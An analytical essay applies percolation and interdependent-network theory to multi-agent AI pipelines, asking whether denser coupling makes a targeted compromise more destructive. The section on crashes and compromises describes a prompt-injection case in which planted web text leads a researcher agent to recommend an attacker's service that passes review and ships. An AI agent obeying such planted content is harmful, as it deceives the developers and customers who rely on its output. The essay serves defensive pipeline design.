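# Cascading failure in multi-agent AI pipelines: does denser coupling make a targeted compromise more destructive?

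## Agent pipelines, coupled networks and what "denser" can mean

An agent pipeline is a group of AI agents that pass outputs to one another and call software tools to complete a task. Each agent works from the others' outputs, so an attacker who influences one agent may be able to spoil the work of several. A cascading failure occurs when a failure in one part of a system causes other parts to fail, which then cause further failures. Pipeline designers decide how densely to link agents to each other and to shared tools, and they want to know whether denser links make an attack on a well-chosen agent more destructive.

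Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009), in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, modelled two networks that depend on each other, such as power stations and the computers that control them, and found that losing a small fraction of nodes in one can fragment both. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) cites this work, alongside flash crashes and ecosystem collapse, to illustrate how networked systems fail in ways that separate systems do not. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, go further, concluding that more interconnectedness implies more vulnerability to risks spreading from an AI system into other systems. They describe power outages that cause internet outages, which then cause further power outages, and expect similar dynamics in AI.

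That conclusion may well hold for some pipelines, but "interconnectedness" covers several kinds of link, and a hijacked agent is a different problem from a failed power station.

### A pipeline of six agents

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes a language-model agent as a large language model plus the software that lets it act. Many agents run in a loop in which the model writes a plan, the software carries out an action, and the result goes back into the model's input. A tool is any outside program the agent can call, such as a search engine or database.

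Suppose a company gives six agents the job of adding currency conversion to its billing software. A planner receives the request and splits it into tasks. One researcher looks up which services publish exchange rates, and a second looks up the tax rules on rounding; both use the same search tool. A coder reads their notes and writes the change into the repository that holds the company's source code. A reviewer reads the change there, tests it, and approves it or sends it back. A publisher takes the approved version from the repository and releases it to customers.

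The planner is an orchestrating agent, which hands out work and combines the results. Reid and colleagues note that the agents under an orchestrator generally cannot see the whole task, so a bad decision by the orchestrator affects everything downstream. The repository is a tool that also serves as shared memory, a store that several agents read from and write to. One agent's output can reach another through shared memory without any message between them, possibly days later.

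Working systems have a similar structure. The AI company Anthropic built its Research product around a lead agent that delegates to subagents working in parallel. *Agyn* (2026) describes a software-engineering team of a manager, a researcher, an engineer and a reviewer, each with its own workspace and tools.

### What percolation measures

A network is a set of nodes and the links that join pairs of them. A node's degree is the number of links it has, and a hub is a node with many more links than most. In the billing pipeline, the planner exchanges messages with all five other agents. Four more links join the workers directly: each researcher to the coder, the coder to the reviewer, and the reviewer to the publisher. That makes nine links with eighteen ends, so the mean degree, k, is 18/6 = 3. The planner has degree 5, the coder 4, the reviewer 3, and the publisher and the two researchers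 2 each.

Percolation theory studies what happens to a network as it loses nodes, either at random or by a rule. Researchers measure the largest group of remaining nodes that can still reach one another. When that group holds a sizeable fraction of a very large network, physicists call it the giant component. *Robustness and resilience of complex networks* (Artime, Grassia and colleagues, 2025) argues that a system must at least be connected in order to function, whatever its function is, which is why researchers use the loss of the giant component as a proxy for the loss of function.

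There is a simple argument for when a giant component exists, which Gross and Barth (2022), in *Network Robustness Revisited*, give in roughly this form. Follow a link to a node and count the further links that lead on from there. If the average count is above one, the walk keeps finding new links until it has covered a finite fraction of the network; if it is below one, the walk dies out. In the simplest random network, where every pair of nodes has the same small chance of a link, the average number of onward links equals k. Now let a random fraction p of the nodes survive. Only a fraction p of the onward links still lead anywhere, the average falls to pk, and the giant component vanishes when pk drops to 1. The percolation threshold is therefore

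$$p_c = \frac{1}{k}.$$

A higher p_c means a more fragile network, because p is the fraction of nodes that survives and the attacker removes 1 − p. A network with p_c = 0.25 holds together until it has lost three quarters of its nodes, while one with p_c = 0.8 falls apart after losing a fifth.

The formula also assumes random wiring, which agent networks may not have. *Emergent Social Structures in Autonomous AI Agent Networks* (2026) mapped the trust links among 626 agents on a system called the Pilot Protocol. The most common degree was 3, the mean about 5 and the highest 39, and the giant component held 412 agents, or 65.8 percent. The paper notes that the mean degree is well above the critical value of 1, but it also takes the giant component's share as a sign that the network is near the percolation threshold. The mean degree is the better guide. A random network with a mean degree of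 5 would have more than 99 percent of its nodes in the giant component, so the share is lower here because the wiring is uneven (66 agents have no links), not because the network is close to collapse.

A six-agent pipeline has no threshold in the strict sense, because a sharp threshold exists only in the limit of a very large network. If the billing pipeline loses any one agent, the other five stay connected. By the percolation measure, losing the coder therefore removes only one node, even though none of the remaining agents writes code. Specialised agents must be connected to do the work, but connection is not nearly sufficient.

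### Crashes, compromises and chosen targets

In percolation, a node is either working or removed. The nearest equivalent of removal for an agent is a crash, where the agent stops producing output. If the coder crashes, no code arrives, and the planner can restart it or give the task to another agent.

A compromised agent, unlike a crashed one, keeps producing output, but an attacker has influenced its content. Suppose an attacker plants text on a web page, the search tool returns the page, and the first researcher recommends an exchange-rate service that the attacker runs. The coder builds the service into the software. The reviewer's tests pass because the service returns plausible rates on the day of the test, and the publisher releases the result. All six agents are running, every link works, and the largest connected group is the whole pipeline. If the researcher had crashed at the start,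 the harm would have been prevented. In percolation analysis, working links are a sign of health, but the corrupted recommendation did its damage through those links. This is the main reason for caution in applying results about removed nodes to compromised agents.

Computer scientists have long treated the two cases separately. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 2019), a reprint of a 1982 paper, studied components that malfunction by giving conflicting information to different parts of a system. It compares them to traitorous generals who send their colleagues different messages, and such faults are still called "Byzantine". *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) applies the idea to language-model agents and distinguishes faulty agents, which follow the rules of the exchange but give wrong answers because of limited ability or some internal error,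 from adversarial agents, which ignore the rules and may send anything, including different messages to different neighbours. The other agents cannot tell which kind they are dealing with.

An accidental error can therefore take the same route as an attack. Reid and colleagues describe a forecasting agent that misreads "10.5K units" on a bar chart as 105K. A purchasing agent accepts the figure and places rush orders for materials to make 105,000 units, and later agents plan around the mistake. We can thus learn something about compromise from experiments with accidental errors, though they probably understate its effects, because an attacker can pick the error that the reviewer is least likely to catch.

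Which agent fails is a separate question from how it fails. In a random failure, every node is equally likely to be hit, whereas in a targeted attack, the attacker picks nodes by their position in the network, for instance by attacking the hubs. *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (Albert, Jeong and Barabási, 2000) showed that networks with a few very large hubs tolerate random failures well but are extremely vulnerable to targeted attacks.

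Even in the six-agent billing pipeline, removing the two best-connected agents does more damage than removing two at random. Of the 15 possible pairs, 13 can be removed without disconnecting the other four agents, and the largest surviving group averages 3.8 agents across all 15. Removing the two best-connected agents, the planner and the coder, leaves a largest group of two, the reviewer and the publisher.

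Finding the best set of targets in a large network is hard. Artime and colleagues point out that an exhaustive search over just 50 nodes would have to test about 10^15 combinations. But six agents have only 64 possible subsets, and an attacker who knows how the pipeline fits together can check them all by hand in an afternoon, so the difficulty of the search doesn't protect a pipeline that small.

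### Three things "denser coupling" can mean

Designers can add connectivity links, which raise the mean degree k and help nodes stay attached to the working part of their network. If the second researcher can send notes to the coder directly as well as through the planner, the coder can still get those notes when the planner crashes.

They can also make more nodes depend on another network. Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin (2010), in *Interdependent networks*, measure this by the coupling strength q, the fraction of nodes in one network that depend on a node in the other. A dependent node fails when the node it relies on fails. In the billing pipeline, one can treat the agents as the first network and the tools, with the machines that run them, as the second. Both researchers need the search tool, and the coder, the reviewer and the publisher need the repository, so q for the agents is 5/6.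 If the researchers could work from saved documents during a search outage, q would fall to 3/6 without changing which agents communicate. The model fits the pipeline only loosely, because in the model each dependent node relies on its own partner, while in the pipeline three agents share one repository.

Alternatively, they can add message links along which a corrupted claim can travel. The important quantity is then the adoption probability, the chance that an agent accepts a corrupted claim when one upstream agent sends it. The number of links and the adoption probability can vary separately. For example, *Looking Forward* (2025), which discusses the reliability of AI agents, recommends that a planning agent accept a model's output only if it passes robustness checks. This rule lowers the adoption probability without removing any links.

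A single new connection can count under all three headings. Suppose the designers connect the first researcher directly to the reviewer. This increases connectivity, because the reviewer has another route to the research if the coder or the planner crashes. If the designers also forbid the reviewer to approve anything without the researcher's notes, they create a dependency, and a crash of the researcher halts the review. The connection also allows a false recommendation to reach the reviewer without passing through the coder, although it lets the reviewer compare the coder's work with the original research.

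These effects can push in opposite directions. Hu, Ksherim and colleagues (2011), in *Percolation in Interdependent and Interconnected Networks*, illustrate this with Europe's airports and railways. When an airport closes, passengers can continue by rail, so the railway makes the transport system more robust. But many passengers reach the airport by train, so a railway failure also disrupts air traffic. In their model, connectivity links between the two networks raise robustness and dependency links lower it. Reuven Cohen co-authored both this paper and the later one by Kolt and colleagues, which leaves out this distinction in its remark on interconnectedness. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which also cites Buldyrev and colleagues, more carefully ties the significance of connectivity to the functions and dependencies involved, not just the number of connections.

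The formal model in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) uses the same links to represent both what an agent needs and what can infect it. A compromise crosses each link of the model's "dependency graph" with a fixed probability. The compromise starts at a random agent, so the model doesn't show what an attacker would gain by choosing where to start.

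### Two readings of "more destructive"

Suppose, using invented numbers, that compromising a random agent in a sparsely linked pipeline spoils 20 percent of releases, while compromising the planner spoils 50 percent. After the designers add links, these figures rise to 60 and 70 percent. The attack on the planner is now more destructive in the sense of total damage, but less so in the sense of its advantage over an attack on a random agent, which has fallen from 30 percentage points to 10.

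A claim that density makes targeted attacks worse could be true of total damage but false of the advantage an attacker gains by choosing the target. Total damage matters when deciding whether to add the links at all. The attacker's advantage matters when deciding where to put the defences, because the larger it is, the stronger the case for guarding the planner more than the other agents instead of spreading protection evenly.

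Both readings also need a measure of damage, and network researchers have not settled on one. Artime and colleagues report that, depending on the application, researchers count a network as dismantled when its largest component has shrunk to between 1 and 80 percent of the original size. For a pipeline, one could count the agents that accept a corrupted claim or check whether the released software is wrong. In the billing example, four agents might accept the false recommendation before the reviewer stops it, and no customer would notice, but an attacker who compromised only the publisher would get their version to every customer.

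## How random failures cascade between interdependent networks

The giant component of a single random network shrinks smoothly to nothing as the network's surviving fraction p falls towards 1/k. Buldyrev and colleagues analysed two such networks, A and B, that depend on each other. The networks have equal numbers of nodes, and the connectivity links in each are placed at random, independently of those in the other. Every node in A has one partner in B, and dependency links join the partners in both directions, so the coupling strength q is 1.

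A node fails if its partner in the other network fails or if it becomes disconnected from the giant component of its own network, because the model treats every smaller cluster as failed.

### The cascade step by step

The damage begins when a random fraction 1 − p of the nodes in A disappears, along with their partners in B. The rest follows from the two failure rules:

1. The missing nodes leave A in pieces. Every node outside A's giant component fails, and so does its partner in B.
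2. B has different links, so it breaks along different lines. Every node outside B's giant component fails, and so does its partner in A.
3. A now has fewer nodes than it had after step 1, so more of it may come loose. The process returns to step 1 and repeats until a round passes with no new failures.

What remains is the mutual giant component, the set of nodes that stays connected in both networks at once.

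Suppose that both networks have a mean degree of 4 and that the initial failure removes 30 percent of A's nodes. In the step-by-step solution of the model, A's giant component then holds 64.7 percent of the original nodes. After the failures pass to B, B's giant component holds 58.5 percent. The share falls to 56.7 percent in A, then 56.1 percent in B, and the cascade stops at 55.8 percent. The coupling makes the final giant component about nine percentage points smaller than it would be if A were on its own, a serious loss but not a catastrophic one.

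If the initial failure removes 40 percent of the nodes, the same calculation gives a component of 52.7 percent, then 43.4, 39.1, 36.4 and 34.3. The losses shrink to about 1.4 points a step when about 30 percent of the nodes are left, but then they grow again, so a slowdown doesn't mean the cascade is ending. The component falls to 22.1 percent, 18.3 and 11.4, and is gone on the fifteenth step.

Valdez, Shekhtman and colleagues (2020) point out in their review, *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks*, that this slow stretch gives operators a chance to stop the cascade with few resources. It also makes a slowing cascade poor evidence that the system will survive.

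### The equations

The model has an exact solution because each step is a single-network problem. B's links have nothing to do with A's, so the nodes that B loses through A are a random sample as far as B's links are concerned. (This holds for random initial failures; an attacker who picks out the best-connected nodes breaks the assumption.) Let g_A(y) be the share of remaining nodes that belong to A's giant component when a random fraction y of A is left, and define g_B(x) in the same way for B. When the cascade has finished,

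$$x = p\,g_A(y), \qquad y = p\,g_B(x).$$

Here x is the fraction of B's nodes that survive damage from outside B. Such a node must have escaped the initial failure, which has probability p, and its partner must belong to A's giant component, which has probability g_A(y). The second equation is the same condition for A. The mutual giant component consists of the nodes counted in x that also belong to B's giant component, so its size is x·g_B(x), or equivalently xy/p.

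For two random networks with the same mean degree, the pair of equations reduces to one. Son, Grassberger and Paczuski (2011), in *Are Percolation Transitions always Sharpened by Making Networks Interdependent?*, reached it by a shorter route that they showed to be exactly equivalent. Let S be the fraction of all nodes in the component. A node has on average kS links to members of the component, and in a random network the chance that it has none is e^(−kS). An isolated network therefore satisfies

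$$S = p\,(1 - e^{-kS}),$$

since a node must survive the initial failure and have at least one link to the component. Under mutual dependence it needs at least one such link in A and at least one in B, which squares the bracket:

$$S = p\,(1 - e^{-kS})^2.$$

### Why the collapse is sudden

Everything distinctive about the model comes from that square. The right-hand side of each equation can be plotted as a curve against S, along with the diagonal on which the two sides are equal. The size of the component is the value of S where the curve crosses the diagonal.

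For the isolated network, the curve starts at the origin with slope pk and bends downwards. While pk is above 1, the curve is initially above the diagonal and crosses it further along. As p falls, the crossing moves back towards the origin and reaches it when pk = 1, so the component shrinks continuously to zero.

With mutual dependence, the curve is flat at the origin. When S is small, a node's chance of a link to the component is about kS in each network, and its chance of having both is about (kS)². Halving a small component therefore cuts that chance to about a quarter. A small component can't sustain itself at any value of p, so the curve can meet the diagonal again only at a much larger S. When p is large, it crosses the diagonal twice. Sharabi, Bashan and colleagues (2026), who use the same construction for a different kind of network in *Percolation on interdependent one-dimensional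 long-range networks*, explain that the cascade stops at the upper crossing and that the lower one is unstable. As p falls, the curve sinks and the crossings move closer together, until at p_c they merge where the curve just touches the diagonal. Any further damage separates the curve from the diagonal, leaving S = 0 as the only solution.

The touching point is easy to find. The curve and the diagonal must agree in height and in slope there, and combining the two conditions gives e^(kS) − 1 = 2kS. The solution is kS = 1.2564, and putting this back into the equation for S gives

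$$p_c = \frac{2.4554}{k}, \qquad S_c = \frac{1.2564}{k}.$$

With k = 4, the threshold is 0.614 and the component at the threshold holds 31 percent of the nodes. There is no stable state between 31 percent and zero. This also explains the slow stretch in the cascade at p = 0.6, where the curve passes just below the diagonal and the cascade must move through the narrow gap between them before it can speed up.

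In finite networks, the jump is spread over a range of p in which either outcome is possible. Buldyrev and colleagues simulated pairs of networks with 128,000 nodes each, very close to the threshold, and some runs ended with a mutual giant component while others ended in complete fragmentation. The range narrows in proportion to one over the square root of the number of nodes.

### The collapse needs a return path

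Is it the dependence itself that makes the collapse sudden, or the fact that it runs both ways? One can separate the two by letting B depend on A while A ignores B. A then behaves as an isolated network, and its component satisfies S = p(1 − e^(−4S)). The nodes of B whose partners lie in that component are a random fraction S of B, and by the ordinary rule for a single network, B keeps a giant component as long as S is above 1/4. Setting S = 1/4 gives

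$$p_c = \frac{0.25}{1 - e^{-1}} = 0.395.$$

At this threshold, a quarter of A's nodes still work, while B's component has shrunk continuously to zero. The calculation is a special case of the partial-coupling model of Parshani and colleagues, with every node of B dependent on A and no node of A dependent on B.

| Dependence (k = 4) | Threshold p_c | Working part at p = 0.7 | Working part at p = 0.6 | At the threshold |
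|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.250 | 65% | 53% | shrinks gradually to zero |
| B on A only | 0.395 | 59% of B | 43% of B | shrinks gradually to zero |
| Mutual | 0.614 | 56% | 0 | drops from 31% to zero |

The three arrangements differ by less than ten points when 70 percent of the nodes survive the initial failure. When 60 percent survive, two remain moderately intact and the third has collapsed completely. One-way dependence makes B more fragile than it would be alone, but the damage passes from A to B once and stops there. B's losses can cause new losses in A only if A also depends on B.

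Many dependencies in software are one-way. In the billing pipeline, the coder needs the repository, but the repository keeps running if the coder crashes.

A sudden collapse also requires a strong enough return path. Parshani and colleagues let network B depend entirely on network A and varied q_A, the fraction of A that depends on B. When q_A is below 0.208, failures still pass back and forth, but the transition is gradual; above that value it is abrupt. For k = 4, their equations put the threshold at 0.457 when q_A = 0.208. At q_A = 0.5, the threshold is 0.536, and B's component drops from 17 percent to zero. At q_A = 1, where the dependence is fully mutual, the threshold is 0.614 and the drop is from 31 percent. The threshold therefore rises with coupling strength, as does the size of the jump once q_A exceeds 0.208.

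### Two kinds of density, opposite effects

When the networks depend fully on each other, adding connectivity links lowers the threshold from 0.818 at a mean degree of 3 to 0.614 at 4 and 0.307 at 8. Adding dependency links raises it, as the figures for q_A show.

Two fully interdependent networks each need a mean degree of 9.8 to be as robust as an isolated network with a mean degree of 4. If their mean degree is below 2.4554, the pair has no mutual giant component even before anything fails, whereas an isolated network has a giant component at any mean degree above 1.

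Adding links to only one of the networks also helps. If A keeps a mean degree of 4 while B's doubles to 8, the threshold falls from 0.614 to 0.454. Leaving B unchanged and cutting the fraction of A that depends on it from all to about a fifth lowers the threshold by almost exactly the same amount. Buldyrev and colleagues noted in a later review that the more the two mean degrees differ, the closer the pair comes to behaving like a single network, with a gradual transition at 1/k. A very well-connected network hardly ever loses nodes through fragmentation, so it causes almost no further failures in its partner.

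Connectivity lowers the threshold, but a sudden collapse also requires a minimum amount of it. Parshani and colleagues showed that an abrupt transition can occur only if 4(a − 1)(b − 1) is greater than 1, where a and b are the mean degrees of the two networks. If these are equal, both must be above 1.5. Sparser networks collapse gradually at every coupling strength, because they would already have fragmented at the coupling needed for an abrupt transition. Adding connectivity links may therefore let a system survive more damage but give less warning before it fails.

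### Why hubs stop protecting the system

Hubs protect a single network from random failure because most failures hit nodes with few links, and the surviving hubs keep the rest connected. The standard example is a scale-free network, in which the share of nodes with degree k is proportional to k^(−λ). If λ is between 2 and 3, an infinitely large scale-free network keeps a giant component as long as a nonzero fraction of its nodes survives random failure, so p_c = 0.

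Buldyrev and colleagues found that mutual dependence reverses this. Even coupled scale-free networks have a threshold above zero, and among the networks they compared with a mean degree of 4, those with the broadest spread of degrees had the highest thresholds.

One reason is that partners are paired at random, so a node with a hundred links in A probably has a partner with only two or three in B. That partner is easily cut off, and when it fails, the hub fails too, along with all its links. The other reason is that, for a fixed mean degree, a network with hubs must also have many poorly connected nodes, and a cascade removes these first.

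One of their examples shows how large the reversal is. Two coupled scale-free networks with λ = 3 and at least two links per node have a threshold of about 0.752. Their mean degree works out at 3.58. Two coupled random networks with the same mean degree would have a threshold of 0.686, so they would survive more damage. Without coupling, the scale-free network would have a threshold of zero and the random network a threshold of 0.279.

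At intermediate coupling, scale-free networks can collapse in two stages. *Percolation of Partially Interdependent Scale-free Networks* (2012) describes cases in which the giant component first drops sharply to a smaller size and then shrinks gradually to zero, which does not happen with a pair of random networks. Valdez and colleagues report that when only some nodes can be made independent of the other network, choosing the hubs protects the system much better than choosing the same number of nodes at random. The hubs then keep their links even if their former partners fail, so a core of them can survive when everything else collapses.

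### When extra dependencies help

So far each dependent node has relied on a single partner. If a node has several partners, the outcome depends on whether it needs all of them or any one of them.

Shao, Buldyrev and colleagues (2010), in *Cascade of failures in coupled network systems with multiple support-dependent relations*, studied nodes that can run on any one support. Their example is a communication station that can draw power from any of several power stations. The dependency links run from randomly chosen supports to randomly chosen nodes, and each node has on average c of them. If only A suffers an initial failure and both networks have mean degree k, the surviving components satisfy

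$$S_A = p\,(1 - e^{-cS_B})(1 - e^{-kS_A}), \qquad S_B = (1 - e^{-cS_A})(1 - e^{-kS_B}).$$

The new factor, 1 − e^(−cS), is the chance that at least one of a node's supports is still working. With k = 4 and an average of four supports, the threshold is about 0.43, compared with 0.614 when each node has a single partner. Solving the same equations with eight supports gives 0.31. As the number grows, the threshold approaches 0.25, the value for an isolated network, because a node with enough alternatives hardly depends on the other network. The transition remains abrupt for any finite number of supports, but the jump shrinks as the number grows.

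Here adding dependency links makes the system more robust, the opposite of what happens when q rises. But with an average of two supports per node, the equations give a threshold of 0.83, much worse than when each node has one guaranteed partner, partly because random placement leaves 13.5 percent of the nodes with no support. The supports are also not reciprocal, so a failure can spread from a node to its dependents, then to their dependents, and so on. In the original model, no other node depends directly on a failed pair.

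A similar reversal occurs when the number of networks grows. In the original model, adding a third network can only do harm, since every node then has to stay connected in three networks instead of two. Radicchi and Bianconi (2016), in *Redundant interdependencies boost the robustness of multiplex networks*, found this hard to reconcile with the many real systems that have several layers of connections, and doubted that such systems would have evolved to use extra resources only to become more fragile. They changed the model so that each node's copy in a layer needs only one of the node's other copies to be working. With two layers this is the same as the original model, but with three, one copy can fail while the other two keep working.

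This rule changes the lowest mean degree at which an undamaged system has a mutual giant component. With two layers, that minimum is 2.46. Adding a third layer raises it to 3.09 if nodes need all three. If any two are enough, it falls to 1.82, and the jump at the threshold is also smaller. Radicchi and Bianconi also applied both rules to 183 US airports in January 2014, using the flights of American, Delta and United as the three layers. Adding the third airline enlarged the set of airports connected by at least two carriers, and the advantage persisted until about half of the airports had been removed.

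The comparison favors redundancy more than it may appear to. In the redundant model, the initial damage strikes each copy of a node separately, so a node can lose one copy and keep the others. A single cause that knocked out every copy at once would leave the node no alternative. The same applies to the supports in Shao and colleagues' model, where four power stations provide the full benefit of four supports only if they can fail one at a time.

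### When does interdependence make the collapse sharper?

The original results suggested that coupling networks generally turns a gradual transition into an abrupt one. Son and colleagues agreed about random networks but found that this doesn't hold for lattices, where nodes sit on a grid and link only to their neighbours. Near a gradual transition, the size of the component is roughly proportional to (p − p_c)^β. A smaller β means a steeper fall, and β = 0 means a jump. They measured β = 0.172 for two coupled square lattices and 0.139 for a single one. In three dimensions, the values were 0.51 and 0.417. The coupled lattices therefore fail gradually, and less sharply than a single lattice.

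*The extreme vulnerability of interdependent spatially embedded networks* (2012) appears to reach the opposite conclusion, also for pairs of square lattices. It finds that any coupling strength above zero produces an abrupt collapse, and that full coupling raises the threshold from 0.593 to 0.826. Random networks can tolerate some coupling before the transition becomes abrupt, so lattices are more vulnerable by this measure.

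Both results hold because the two studies pair nodes differently. Son and colleagues made each site depend on the site at the same position in the other lattice, while the 2012 paper paired sites at random. When partners share a position, a hole in one lattice creates a hole in the same place in the other, so the damage mostly returns to an area that has already failed. Under random pairing, a hole in one lattice removes sites scattered across the other, which then cuts off nodes in intact areas. Valdez and colleagues describe work on intermediate cases, where a node's partner may lie anywhere within a certain distance. The collapse becomes abrupt once that distance exceeds about eight lattice spacings.

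*Comment on "Percolation transitions are not always sharpened by making networks interdependent"* (Berezin, Bashan and Havlin, 2013) responded to Son and colleagues, who published a reply. Larger simulations in *Percolation transitions in the survival of interdependent agents on multiplex networks* (Grassberger, 2015) again showed a gradual transition for lattices in fewer than four dimensions and an abrupt one for five-dimensional lattices and random networks.

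Sharabi and colleagues recently ran the cleanest test. They placed nodes along a line and varied how common links between distant nodes were, so that the same model could range from an almost random network to an almost purely local one. When partners sat at the same position, the transition was abrupt if long links were common and gradual if they were rare. As the network grew a thousandfold, the largest jump stayed at half of the nodes in one setting with many long links, but shrank from 31 percent of the nodes to 2 percent in a more local setting. They then reassigned the partners at random without changing the networks. The collapse became abrupt in every setting, and the threshold rose by 9 to 13 percent in the more local networks. Since only the pairing had changed, the scattering of failures must be responsible for the difference.

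Similarity between the two networks has a related effect. If A and B had identical links, any group of nodes connected in A would also be connected in B, and the cascade would end after its first step. Real pairs share only some of their links. According to *Percolation in real interdependent networks* (2015), the transition is gradual when the shared links dominate those found in only one network. The paper gives examples of real systems whose networks share a core of important links.

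### From the model to physical systems

Most of this evidence comes from mathematics and from simulations that check it. Sharabi and colleagues mention that physicists recently built interdependent networks out of disordered superconductors. This shows that such a system can be built from real materials, but not that the power grids and control networks that inspired the model follow its rules.

The model assumes that every node outside the network's largest connected piece fails, but power grids break this assumption. A part of a grid that has its own generators can keep supplying electricity after it separates from the rest, and operators sometimes split a grid on purpose to stop a cascade. Valdez and colleagues, including Buldyrev and Havlin from the original paper, state that the model does not apply directly to a power grid and its control system, which served only as an illustration.

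The result depends heavily on this rule. The same review describes a version in which a cluster keeps working if it has at least a minimum number of nodes. When that minimum is small, the collapse tends to be gradual, even though every node still has a partner in the other network. If a node can work alone, fragmentation causes no failures that could spread back and forth between the networks. The sudden collapse therefore requires both two-way dependencies and nodes that fail when they are cut off from the main body of their own network.

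## What happens in these models when the attacker chooses the targets

The thresholds so far assume that the first failures are random. An attacker who knows the network can instead choose nodes by how many links they have, or by whether a node in the other network depends on them. Coupling changes how much damage each choice does.

### Turning a targeted attack into a random one

Huang, Gao and colleagues (2010), in *Robustness of interdependent networks under targeted attack*, took the model of two mutually dependent networks and replaced the random failure with an attack weighted by degree. The attacker removes nodes from network A one at a time. The chance that the next victim is node i, which has k_i links, is

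$$W_i = \frac{k_i^{\alpha}}{\sum_j k_j^{\alpha}}.$$

When α is 0, the attack is random. When α is 1, a node with eight links is eight times as likely to be attacked next as a node with one. As α grows without limit, the attacker targets nodes in strict order from most to least connected. Negative values describe a network whose hubs are well defended, so poorly connected nodes tend to fail first.

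The random case was solvable because the missing nodes were a random sample, which is no longer true in A. Huang and colleagues solve the targeted case by replacing A with a different network. When a fraction p of the nodes is left, a node with k_i links has survived with probability f raised to the power k_i^α, where f is a number between 0 and 1 chosen so that the average survival probability is p. These probabilities determine how many links the survivors have and how many of those links still lead to other survivors. Huang and colleagues then construct a second network, A′, which would look the same as the attacked A after losing the same fraction of its nodes at random. The rest of the cascade follows the same rules as in the random case, because a node's degree in A is independent of its partner's position in B. A targeted attack on A and B therefore has the same outcome as a random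 attack on A′ and B.

For a random network with mean degree k and α = 1, this takes only a few lines. A node survives with probability f^(k_i). The average of that over all the nodes is e^(k(f−1)), and setting it equal to p gives

$$f = 1 + \frac{\ln p}{k}.$$

Before the attack, the survivors had fewer links than average, kf instead of k. Each of those links leads to another survivor with probability pf instead of p, because the attack removes well-connected nodes first. The survivors therefore keep kpf² links each, compared with kp after a random attack of the same size. So A′ is a random network with mean degree kf², and the factor f² measures how much the attacker gains by choosing the targets.

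### Defending the hubs

An isolated scale-free network is already robust to random failure, and defending its hubs makes it safer still. Huang and colleagues found that this defence works far less well when networks are coupled. They took two fully coupled scale-free networks with λ = 2.8 and a mean degree of 4, and removed nodes from one network, A, in order from least to most connected. The system collapsed once 54 percent of A's nodes were gone, which puts the threshold at about 0.46 of nodes remaining. The threshold for the same network on its own is 0.

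As with random failures, hubs are vulnerable because they depend on partners in the other network. B loses nodes at random whatever the order of removal in A, and some of A's hubs fail because their partners were among the nodes lost. The defence protects a hub from direct attack, but the hub still fails if its partner does. Valdez and colleagues reported that a different measure, making the hubs independent of the other network, was effective.

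Defending hubs still helps. The threshold falls as α becomes more negative, and it falls most in networks with the broadest spread of degrees, which also lose most when the attacker targets the hubs.

### What targeting saves the attacker

Suppose that the attacker removes a fraction 1 − p of the nodes from each of two coupled random networks with a mean degree of 4. This is a heavier attack than the one-sided failure described earlier. A pair of partners survives only if the attacker misses both of them, which has probability p², so under random attack the threshold satisfies 4p² = 2.4554. With α = 1, the factor f² enters as before:

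$$\text{isolated: } 4pf^2 = 1, \qquad \text{coupled: } 4p^2f^2 = 2.4554, \qquad f = 1 + \frac{\ln p}{4}.$$

The preprint by Huang and colleagues gives the coupled condition with f instead of f². This must be a mistake, because the equations just before it contain f², as do those in later papers on the same model. Using the printed condition would put the threshold at 0.806 and nearly halve the apparent benefit of targeting.

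Under the correct conditions, targeting raises the threshold of the isolated network from 0.250 to 0.412, so the attacker has to remove 58.8 percent of the nodes instead of 75 percent, or 22 percent fewer. For the coupled pair, the threshold rises from 0.783 to 0.823, so the attacker has to remove 17.7 percent of each network instead of 21.7 percent, or 18 percent fewer. The coupled system is much easier to destroy with or without targeting, but targeting helps the attacker slightly less there than in the isolated network.

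Coupling does not always have this effect. At a mean degree of 8, the same conditions give a saving of 8.2 percent for the isolated network and 8.7 percent for the coupled pair, so the order reverses. In both cases, targeting helps the attacker less when networks are better connected, because their nodes differ less in relative terms.

Weighting by degree is also a fairly mild form of targeting. If the attacker removes nodes in strict order of degree, the isolated network with a mean degree of 4 collapses after losing 36 percent of its nodes, and the coupled pair collapses after losing just under 12 percent of each network. These figures are 52 and 46 percent lower than under random removal. Strict targeting is therefore much more efficient than weighting by degree, but the difference in reduction between the isolated and coupled cases stays small.

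*Robustness in Interdependent Networks* (2014), an Oxford dissertation, applies the method to an attack on A alone. With a mean degree of 6, targeting raises the threshold from 0.409 to 0.471, which the dissertation describes as more effective than a random attack "but not by very much". At a mean degree of 4, its equations give a rise from 0.614 to 0.682. The dissertation attributes the modest effect to the narrow spread of degrees in a random network, where even the best-connected nodes have degrees not far above the mean. In its simulations of coupled scale-free networks, the same kind of attack was extremely effective. The percentages above therefore apply to random networks, and a system organised around a few hubs would be more vulnerable to targeting.

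### Partial coupling

*Percolation of partially interdependent networks under targeted attack* (Dong, Gao and colleagues, 2012) extended the method to networks in which only a fraction q of the nodes have partners. It found that attacks favouring high-degree nodes make the system more vulnerable at every coupling strength. Its equations also show how many fewer nodes a targeted attacker has to remove at each value of q. The figures below are for two random networks with a mean degree of 4, both under attack, with α = 1 for the targeted case.

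| Coupling strength q | Threshold, random | Threshold, targeted | Nodes to remove, random | Nodes to remove, targeted | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.412 | 75% | 59% | 22% |
| 0.25 | 0.333 | 0.492 | 67% | 51% | 24% |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.632 | 50% | 37% | 26% |
| 0.75 | 0.683 | 0.751 | 32% | 25% | 22% |
| 1 | 0.783 | 0.823 | 22% | 18% | 18% |

Both thresholds in the table rise as coupling strengthens, so stronger coupling helps either attacker. The attacker's relative saving rises and then falls, peaking near the coupling strength at which the collapse becomes abrupt. In percentage points of the network, the saving falls throughout, from 16 points at q = 0 to 4 at q = 1.

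Targeting also lowers the value of q above which the collapse becomes abrupt, from 0.5 under random attack to about 0.454 under the targeted attack. A system with q = 0.48 would therefore decline gradually under random failures but collapse suddenly under the targeted attack, which could surprise an operator who had only seen random failures.

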